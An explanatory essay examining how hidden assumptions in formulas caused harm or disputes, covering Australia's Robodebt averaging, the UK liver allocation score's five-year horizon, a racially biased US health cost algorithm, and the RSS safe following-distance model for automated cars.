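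In January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services its objections, possibly without the written legal advice. SBS reported from the hearings that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that Social Services had legal advice and had not handed it over. But Human Services did learn the substance of the advice. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, told the inquiry that he had understood the message at all times. He rewrote a draft briefing for ministers to remove the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", along with any mention of needing new legislation.

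Social Services restored the legal warning to the briefing, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it. The government expected the package that included this measure to save $1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the measure.

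### Three more years

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Recipients complained to the press, and critics questioned whether averaging was lawful. In January 2017 the department paused the scheme to fix problems in how it operated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it then resumed.

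The Ombudsman had relied on what the departments gave it. Social Services had obtained a second, more favourable legal opinion in 2017, after the investigation started. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

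InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior Human Services lawyer, told the inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions also repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, advised that parts of the process did not comply with the legislation.

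### The department's defence

Human Services publicly defended averaging as a "last resort", used only when people did not supply better information. The department did ask first, but it used averaging for everyone who did not answer, in a system that sent out thousands of letters a day. Averaging also turned an unexplained difference between two databases into a legal debt.

The other defence was that nothing had changed, because the department had always averaged. This was also partly true. Averaging was lawful in some cases, and staff had used it before 2015. But the Royal Commission found that they had done so relatively seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting that the result was reliable. Recipients who confirmed that they had earned a regular wage were confirming the formula's assumption of steady earnings, and the new scheme applied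 the formula without this check.

The dispute over past practice is not fully settled. The Royal Commission rejected Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice when a recipient did not respond. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argues that the NACC's report also shows his evidence was not untrue. Even if he is right, earlier use of averaging does not show that staff could lawfully average without other evidence of income.

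### The courts and the money

Victoria Legal Aid, which represented people with debts in the Federal Court, argued that the financial year was an "irrelevant and arbitrary period" for deciding what someone was due in a given fortnight. The government conceded one of these cases, Deanna Amato's, in November 2019, and a class action for everyone else began the same month. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

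The government admitted in the class action that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody knows how much of this money they owed, because the government cancelled the debts instead of recalculating them all.

In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of $112 million on top of the refunds. It also declared that a decision to raise a debt was invalid if it relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly wage. This amounts to writing down the missing assumption about when averaging applies, and requiring that it be checked.

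The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He said that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen, and two claimants sought to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

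The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a payment of up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

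The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money that the government had no legal basis to claim.

SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a Public Service Commission taskforce found 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, Withnell and Wilson. It did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

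### An error or a choice

People who make an error in a formula usually correct it when someone points it out. By that test, Robodebt began as an error and had become a choice by early 2015. The June 2014 minute reads like an honest mistake by people who were not lawyers. After Social Services objected, Human Services could have changed the calculation or asked Parliament to change the law, but it changed the description instead.

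Not everyone involved made that choice. Cabinet members who read the March proposal could not have learned from it that the scheme used averaging. Morrison could have found out, and the Royal Commission criticised him for not asking why legislation was no longer needed. The 2026 findings support deliberate deception by two officials. More people seem to have avoided asking a question whose answer they might not have liked. No court has tried the misfeasance claim.

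Dividing yearly income by 26 made two policy decisions look like a technical detail. The first was to assess benefits on yearly income. Parliament could have decided openly to do this, as it does for income tax. The woman in the example would then have lost her $6,500 of benefit, and a minister would have had to explain why someone with no income for six months should get no help. The second decision was to make recipients find their own payslips. The government could instead have kept the fortnightly rule and paid staff to collect payslips from employers. The 2014 minute had suggested promoting the scheme as a way to relieve third parties of this kind of work.

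The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such measures, that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that the government publish the rules and algorithms it uses for automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The first two might have stopped Robodebt in March 2015, when Cabinet approved the scheme only because it didn't know about the averaging. Publishing the algorithm would probably have done less, because critics had worked out the method by the end of 2016 and the scheme ran for almost three more years. The tribunal also understood the method, and its rulings could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

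## Health need written as a score

Robodebt went wrong because it counted earnings by the year, while the law counted them by the fortnight. The United Kingdom's method of allocating donated livers also depends on a time period, but no law had set it. About 700 people were waiting for a liver in 2023, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

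In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, replaced a regional system for offering livers with a national one. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* states the aim of giving each liver to the patient most likely to benefit, which should increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. However, the formula used to represent this aim counts only the next five years.

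### The transplant benefit score

A transplant program can rank patients by need, meaning how soon they would die without a transplant, or by utility, meaning how long they would live with one. It can also rank them by benefit, which is the difference between the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation comparing all three with the system then in use, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the method in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then used a separate group of past patients to simulate who would have received each liver.

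Let W(t) be the probability that a patient is still alive after t years without a transplant, and T(t) the same probability with the liver on offer. Both curves start at 1 and fall. The area under a survival curve from 0 to 5 is the average number of the next five years that the patient will live through, so the transplant benefit score is the area between the two curves:

B₅ = ∫₀⁵ [T(t) − W(t)] dt

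The benefit over a whole lifetime is the same integral without the upper limit. Using B₅ instead relies on the domain assumption that the two rank patients in the same order. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation*, an earlier American proposal, also defined benefit as a difference in average survival over five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the score's inputs, which are 16 facts about the patient, including age and several blood tests, and 6 about the donor. Some livers are allocated without the score. Patients in immediate danger come first, and livers from donors whose circulation had stopped go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the computer also has a one-in-ten chance of offering it to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching,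 ranked by waiting time. The designers evidently accepted that some people need a liver for reasons that a prediction of death does not capture.

### Two patients and a horizon

In an invented example, a young patient can expect to live for 3.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of 1.7. An older patient can expect 1.5 and 4.3, a gain of 2.8, and so gets the liver. Because the score counts only the next five years, even a transplant that guaranteed survival would give the young patient a gain of only 2.0, still less than the older patient's 2.8.

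Suppose each patient's death rate, r, stays constant, so that the probability of surviving t years is e^(−rt). The five-year figures then determine r. For the young patient, it is 0.025 a year with a transplant and 0.225 without. For the older patient, it is 0.062 with a transplant and 0.64 without.

| Years counted | Young patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
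| 10 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Whole life | 35.6 | 14.6 |

Over a lifetime the young patient gains more than twice as much as the older one, but over ten years the older patient would still gain more. Real death rates rise with age, so the two gains would probably become equal before year 15. Even so, a recommendation to use a longer horizon is incomplete unless it specifies the length.

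### How age affects the score

About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this makes the first half of the formula almost the same for everyone, at roughly four and a half years. The ranking then depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, though the scheme's supporters had presented survival after the transplant as its main advantage over the old system. The formula leaves out survival beyond year five, which is where young and old patients differ most.

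Researchers published a test of the age effect in 2024. They took the records of 2,093 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, added synthetic data, and calculated the predictions the scheme would make. They measured severity with UKELD, a score based on blood tests. A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
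| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant, out of five years | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

So the scores of equally ill patients differed almost twofold. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when they were too well to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. For comparison, the researchers used the American and Eurotransplant systems, which did not give priority by age.

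Predicted survival without a transplant differs widely among people with the same UKELD, and some of that difference may be an artefact. The researchers warned of biases in waiting-list data. One likely source is that patients leave the list when they get a liver, so the longest records of survival without a transplant come from people who were passed over. If the model overstates how long young patients can wait, it underrates them even over a five-year horizon, and lengthening the horizon would not correct that.

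The effect on waiting times is easier to see. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the difference was 156 days. (The BBC's headline says that young people wait four times longer, but it is the gap that roughly quadrupled.)

Patient groups had predicted this, and in 2015 one of them told the scheme's planners that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The planners therefore knew about the assumption, but many of the people it affected did not. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been on the list since 2021, learned by accident that the score existed. She worked out how it treated age from an online calculator that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, had built with his team. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers' 2024 paper discusses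 the five-year limit without mentioning that it lowers the priority of younger patients.

### Patients with cancer

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, including Harrison (2023), reported a separate fault. Adding liver cancer to a patient's details, and changing nothing else, made the model predict longer survival on the waiting list, which lowered the patient's score. In the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely directed a liver to anyone with cancer.

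Narayanan and colleagues trace this to the use of separate models for patients with and without cancer, which the developers had fitted to different data. The cancer patients in those data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. Each model could then describe its own group reasonably well, so nobody could see the problem by reading either model alone. But the scheme ranked both groups on one list, which assumes that a day predicted by one model means the same as a day predicted by the other.

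NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In a 2025 joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, groups representing liver patients were still asking whether the change had worked.

### Deaths on the list and the case for five years

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. This is good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but weaker evidence for the score itself, because livers became available nationally at the same time, which alone could have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors.

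Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult non-emergency patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025. In the yearly periods since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Those periods include the pandemic, and the percentages are not adjusted for changes in the supply of livers or in who joined the list. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

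The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. This explains why the statistical models stop there, but the formula also gives every later year a value of zero, which is a much stronger claim than that those years are unmeasured. Zero was certainly too low, even though any projection of survival beyond year five would have been uncertain.

NHS Blood and Transplant has mostly defended the scheme as a whole rather than its horizon. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that the priority must be to "prevent patients from dying on the liver transplant waiting list". If that is the only goal, a short horizon is reasonable, because it gives most weight to people who will die soon. But the published aim also mentions life-years, and the working group that proposed the score had been asked to minimise deaths on the list and maximise survival from registration. These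 goals can conflict, as they do for the two invented patients. The choice of a five-year horizon, which looks like a technical detail, settled much of that conflict.

Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any adjustment in favour of one group would inevitably disadvantage another. He is right while livers are scarce, but keeping the horizon at five years also favours one group at the expense of another.

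### The review of the scheme

In April 2025 the patient groups asked for the score to give more weight to years of life gained after the fifth, and to count quality of life. One patient told them of having a secret plan for suicide after a couple of years on the waiting list, and the score does not count that kind of suffering.

The draft of the official review instead recommended a simpler score based on need, according to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response of September 2025. The score would include clinical factors beyond UKELD and, if possible, measures of quality of life, although the review found few validated ways to measure that. The review also recommended that age no longer enter as an unadjusted variable, that patients be able to appeal, and that there be a tool for calculating scores. A score based on need could remove much of the age gap without anyone having to decide how many future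 years should count, but it would give up the attempt to maximise life-years, one of the two original goals.

Changes have been slow. PSC Support was alarmed to read in the draft that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. The allocation policy that NHS Blood and Transplant brought into force that October still ranked most patients on the main adult list by the transplant benefit score.

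### Costs in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the organisers use software to find the patients who need help most. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

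The software used a year of insurance records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the programme, and those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who could recommend them.

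Obermeyer's team used the scores, medical records and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to compare how ill people with the same score were. At the threshold for automatic qualification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and poorer kidney function.

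The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. The difference arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They tended to receive less care, for reasons that include poorer access and lower trust in doctors. If each condition led to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, a predicted cost of $8,000 would correspond to four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. The Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. The software therefore makes a group look healthier when that group receives less care.

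The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, changing only the quantity they predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A model of avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, fell in between. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried an index combining predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

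New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of publication. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health organisations to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The software used age and sex, so such a search would have found it. But the focus on inputs doesn't fit this case well, because the racial bias came from what the software predicted. Narayanan and colleagues make the same complaint about the liver scheme, whose public explanations listed the inputs prominently but gave much less information about the predicted quantity.

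### Why accurate predictions did not help

Both programs used a proxy objective, a measurable quantity in place of the goal. Sorting people by the proxy was enough to cause trouble here, although optimising a proxy can cause more. Developers normally test such a program by comparing its predictions with the actual values recorded later. The cost model passed that test for both Black and white patients. A liver model with perfect knowledge of both survival curves up to year five would still give the young patient 1.7 and the older one 2.8. Better data within those five years would make the ranking more precise without changing what it measures.

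Nobody can directly observe the benefit that the liver score estimates for a patient. Each patient either receives a particular liver or does not, so statisticians can check the two survival curves on different people but cannot check the difference between them for any one person. A model can also be accurate because of the practice it might replace. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted fewer complications from pneumonia in people with asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care, but a hospital that relied on the model might have stopped doing so.

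Comparing the predicted quantity with something outside it exposed both faults. Obermeyer's team compared costs with illness, and the patient groups compared five years with a lifetime.

The two models need different kinds of repair. The liver score measured part of the right thing, so one can improve it by adding later years, though the data grow less certain and someone must decide how far to go. The cost model's developers had to predict something other than spending, because ten years of unequal spending would misrepresent illness much as one year does. The obvious alternative, a count of chronic conditions, is also imperfect. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so the count still understates the illness of people who rarely see a doctor.

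## A safe following distance for automated cars

Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, were more open about their assumptions than the developers of the liver score. Their formula for how closely one car may follow another has a named parameter for each main assumption, so a critic can look up each value and dispute it.

The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes as an alternative to showing that a car is safe by test driving it. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. To show statistically that an automated car is a thousand times safer, engineers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, then start again whenever they changed its planning software.

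RSS instead formalises the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues break this duty into five rules: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule is the easiest to turn into mathematics.

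### Deriving the gap

Two cars are driving in the same lane. In the worst case that the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, during which it accelerates as hard as it can, and then it brakes only as hard as the model requires.

Let v be the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and t the response time. Let a be the rear car's greatest acceleration, b its weakest braking, and B the front car's hardest braking.

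1. While responding, the rear car travels vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a distance of (v + at)²/(2b).
3. The front car stops over a distance of w²/(2B).

The rear car must stop before it has used up the original gap plus the front car's stopping distance. The minimum gap is therefore:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If this is negative, the minimum is zero.

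Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31.5 metres while responding and 136.1 while braking, and the front car travels 56.3 while braking, so the gap has to be 111 metres. About 56 metres of this come from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one, 30 from the distance the rear car would travel at constant speed while responding, and 25 from assuming that it speeds up during that time.

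Suppose a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² and nothing else changes. The car then needs 181.5 metres to brake, so the minimum gap rises to 157 metres. If it keeps a gap of only 111 metres and the worst case happens, it will hit the stationary front car at 16.5 m/s, or about 59 km/h. Water would probably weaken the front car's braking as well, but if both cars lost a quarter of their braking, the minimum gap would still be 138 metres.

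### What the proof establishes

When the gap falls below the minimum, an RSS car must react within the response time and then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. They extend the argument to several lanes and show that if every car follows the rules, no cars collide.

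This is a much weaker claim than "no collisions" on a real road. A car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if another car drives into it, and the only way to rule this out is to leave the car parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore openly replaced the requirement that the car never be in an accident with the requirement that it never cause one.

The new requirement depends on what counts as causing an accident. In RSS, a car that fails to respond properly is responsible, so the claim that a compliant car is never to blame is partly true by definition. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, distinguishes the absence of collisions, which is a theorem, from the claim that the car acted responsibly, which has only an informal argument because the five rules are not formal conditions. A court could accept the theorem and still find a manufacturer negligent for assuming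 dry-road braking in the rain.

The need for a proof also influenced the definition of the duty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. They left this out of the basic rules because it could contradict the duty to brake for the car ahead, and the software would have to evaluate all the vehicles together instead of one at a time. The fifth rule restores part of the omitted duty by requiring evasive action when another driver misbehaves.

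The proof assumes that b is smaller than B, meaning that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. This assumption is easy to miss because it appears in the middle of the proof rather than in the statement being proved. Hasuo lists it among the assumptions and calls it "crucial". *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows what happens without it.

Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4, with the other numbers as before. The formula gives a negative result, so the minimum gap is zero. But the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the response time and by another 6.1 before the two speeds match, so the car needs 9.6 metres. The formula compares only the places where the vehicles would stop. Here the car's calculated stopping place is behind the lorry's, but the car would hit the lorry before reaching it. Koopman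 and colleagues add a check at the moment the speeds are equal.

The case is realistic, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. A proof checker would catch this kind of missing condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along a lane. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. But no theorem prover can establish that a particular car will brake at 4 m/s² on a particular road.

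### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

Koopman and colleagues devote most of their paper to that second problem. Braking depends on the friction between tyres and road, and on how firmly the car presses on the road. Going downhill slightly reduces that pressure, and gravity also pulls the car forward. In the example above, a 6% descent would reduce both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s² and raise the minimum gap from 111 to 131 metres. On a bend, turning the car uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking.

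The safe distance also depends on the condition of the cars and the surface under each one. Brakes lose power when they overheat or get wet, and the front car may stop faster than expected if its owner has fitted better tyres. In snow, the front car could brake on a cleared tyre track while the one behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

The formula also needs measurements of distance and speed. Koopman and colleagues point out that any series of sensor readings has some chance of being badly wrong, so a proof that relies on them cannot be certain. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had dealt with sensing separately, by having at least two independent systems detect each object. They calculated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensors. That calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, which may not be true in heavy rain or fog.

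Assuming the worst-case value for every variable would avoid most of these problems, but it would make the car useless. For two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time, Koopman and colleagues calculate minimum gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice following one with excellent grip.

The 2017 paper already said that the parameters could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop this into a method. They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as icy hills, or flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Each region has its own limits on the parameters and its own proof. The car uses maps, weather reports and its sensors to decide which region it is in, and it might occasionally test its brakes. Their paper is partly a reply from the RSS side,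 since one of the colleagues, Jack Weast, worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research.

They acknowledge that this could look like "shuffling uncertainty around". It does help, because engineers can test the limits for each region on a track. But the car on the wet road still has to detect that its braking has dropped from 4 to 3 m/s² before it needs to brake hard.

In *Vision Zero*, a follow-up to the original paper, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) generalise the safe distance to any pattern of braking, including a gentler one for cars with human drivers. They accept that hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs or an "act of god" would still cause accidents. They assume, rather than measure, that such failures would affect fewer than 1% of dangerous situations, and conclude that RSS in every car could eliminate at least 99% of accidents.

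### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. So far, an industry standard covers part of this. IEEE 2846, issued in 2022 by the IEEE, an engineering association, sets out the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model for automated driving.

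IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses a pedestrian to illustrate what is reasonably foreseeable. A person beside the road could jump in front of a car at any moment, but drivers rely on their experience of what people are likely to do. Similarly, B becomes the hardest reasonably foreseeable braking by the car in front, not the hardest physically possible. The assumption fails if a boulder falls on the front car and stops it instantly.

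RSS replaced "reasonable care" with numbers, but the standard uses the word "reasonably" again to describe the choice of those numbers, so a developer who follows it still has considerable freedom in choosing them. This may be unavoidable, because physics cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose the values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and validate them.

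The people who led the work came largely from the industry. According to a status report (IEEE, 2022), Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo followed as acting chair, and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary. They know the subject well, but their companies have an interest in cars that do not hold up traffic. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025.

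The table shows why the choice of values matters. It assumes that all cars are 5 metres long, travel at 30 m/s and keep exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumptions | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 111 m | 930 |
| Values that Hasuo quotes (response 0.3 s, acceleration 2) | 70 m | 1,440 |
| Rear braking 3 | 157 m | 670 |
| Front braking 10 | 123 m | 850 |
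| Front car can stop instantly | 168 m | 630 |

A driver who follows the common two-second rule leaves 60 metres at this speed. That is enough if both cars brake equally well and the driver behind responds within two seconds without speeding up. An automated car that left 111 metres would be safer in the worst case, but on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the automated car would have to drop back each time.

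Excessive caution can also annoy people. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* describes a prototype that drew "indecent hand gestures" from other drivers because it never broke the speed limit as it crossed the United States. Like the strictest programs in the speed-limit experiment, the prototype lacked the tolerance that people expect.

### Other traffic rules in logic

German law requires a following distance that is "generally" large enough for a driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead "brakes suddenly". *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking a language model's driving decisions, sets this rule beside a formal version. The formal version adds the assumption that the front vehicle can brake harder than the one behind. Anyone who formalises the rule also has to decide when "generally" permits a shorter gap, for example just after another car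 has cut in.

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey work of this kind. Much of it uses temporal logic, which suits rules about what a car must do over time because it has symbols for "always" and "eventually". Researchers have encoded German motorway rules and rules about right of way at junctions. Encoding a whole traffic code is laborious, so they usually start with a small part.

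Traffic rules can conflict, for instance when a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line. Standard deontic logic excludes such conflicts, but engineers often use a "rulebook", which ranks the rules so that the car breaks the least important one. RSS contains such a ranking. Mobileye explains that a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a crash, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings, as long as it does not cause another crash. Somebody has to choose the ranking, and a traffic code may not rank every pair of rules.

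Planning software often has to determine whether a car breaks a rule and how badly. Some temporal logics therefore have a "robustness" measure. If the minimum gap is 111 metres, a gap of 120 metres could score +9 and a gap of 100 metres −11. A car programmed to maximise this score would keep falling further behind, a problem that also affects reward functions for driving. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) avoids this problem by letting each vehicle pursue its own objectives once it meets the legal requirements.

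Language models can do some of the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model got 12 right when it translated the ordinary wording directly, using examples. It got 15 right when it was told to identify the parts of each rule, list the unstated facts and describe the scene before writing code. The difference is only three rules, and newer models may well do better.

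The lists of unstated facts are useful in themselves because a lawyer can correct any that are wrong. One rule forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake where there is a solid white line. For this rule, the model listed the assumption that such a line separates opposing traffic. This is often true, but a solid line can also separate lanes going the same way or mark the edge of the road. The assumption did no harm here because the code separately checks that the other lane is an oncoming one.

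### Use on the road

RSS has come closer to practical use than most of this research. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye were using it in their test fleet. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company plans to compete with the carmakers it supplies. Mobileye says that Volkswagen, which is using its technology, aims to have commercial robotaxis in six cities by the end of 2027. Outsiders can properly judge these cars' following distances only if the operators publish their parameter values.

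*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the car. Any network delay would add to the response time, and in the original example each extra tenth of a second adds about 6 metres to the minimum gap.

Another approach compares an automated car with a good human driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns blame in simulated crashes by replaying them with a reference driver in place of the tested car. Its main reference driver, a model based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, brakes gradually as danger grows. The paper uses RSS only as an additional check, partly because RSS switches abruptly between "safe" and "unsafe".

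Waymo, which runs robotaxis, assesses how well its cars avoid crashes by comparing them with a model of a careful, competent human driver that it developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). Unlike a formula with fixed braking rates, such a model can represent how people respond to danger, but its assumptions about what a careful driver notices and expects are harder to inspect than the value of b.

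## Software proved correct that still failed

The proof about following distances applied to cars, which no formula describes exactly. A program seems better suited to proof because its text already has an exact meaning. Computer scientists can prove mathematically that a program behaves as it should, then have another program check every step. Programs with such proofs have still crashed, lost data and returned wrong answers, usually because the proof took something for granted.

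### What a machine-checked proof takes on trust

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover every input at once. A typical theorem about a program f has this form:

For every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

The precondition P describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs for each input. Together they make up the specification. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) confirms that the theorem follows logically from the definition of f.

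Users, however, run a compiled version of f on a physical computer. The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the theorem to apply to that running program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists its parts as the specification, the verification tools (including the compiler), and the libraries, operating system and hardware. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that anyone has checked them.

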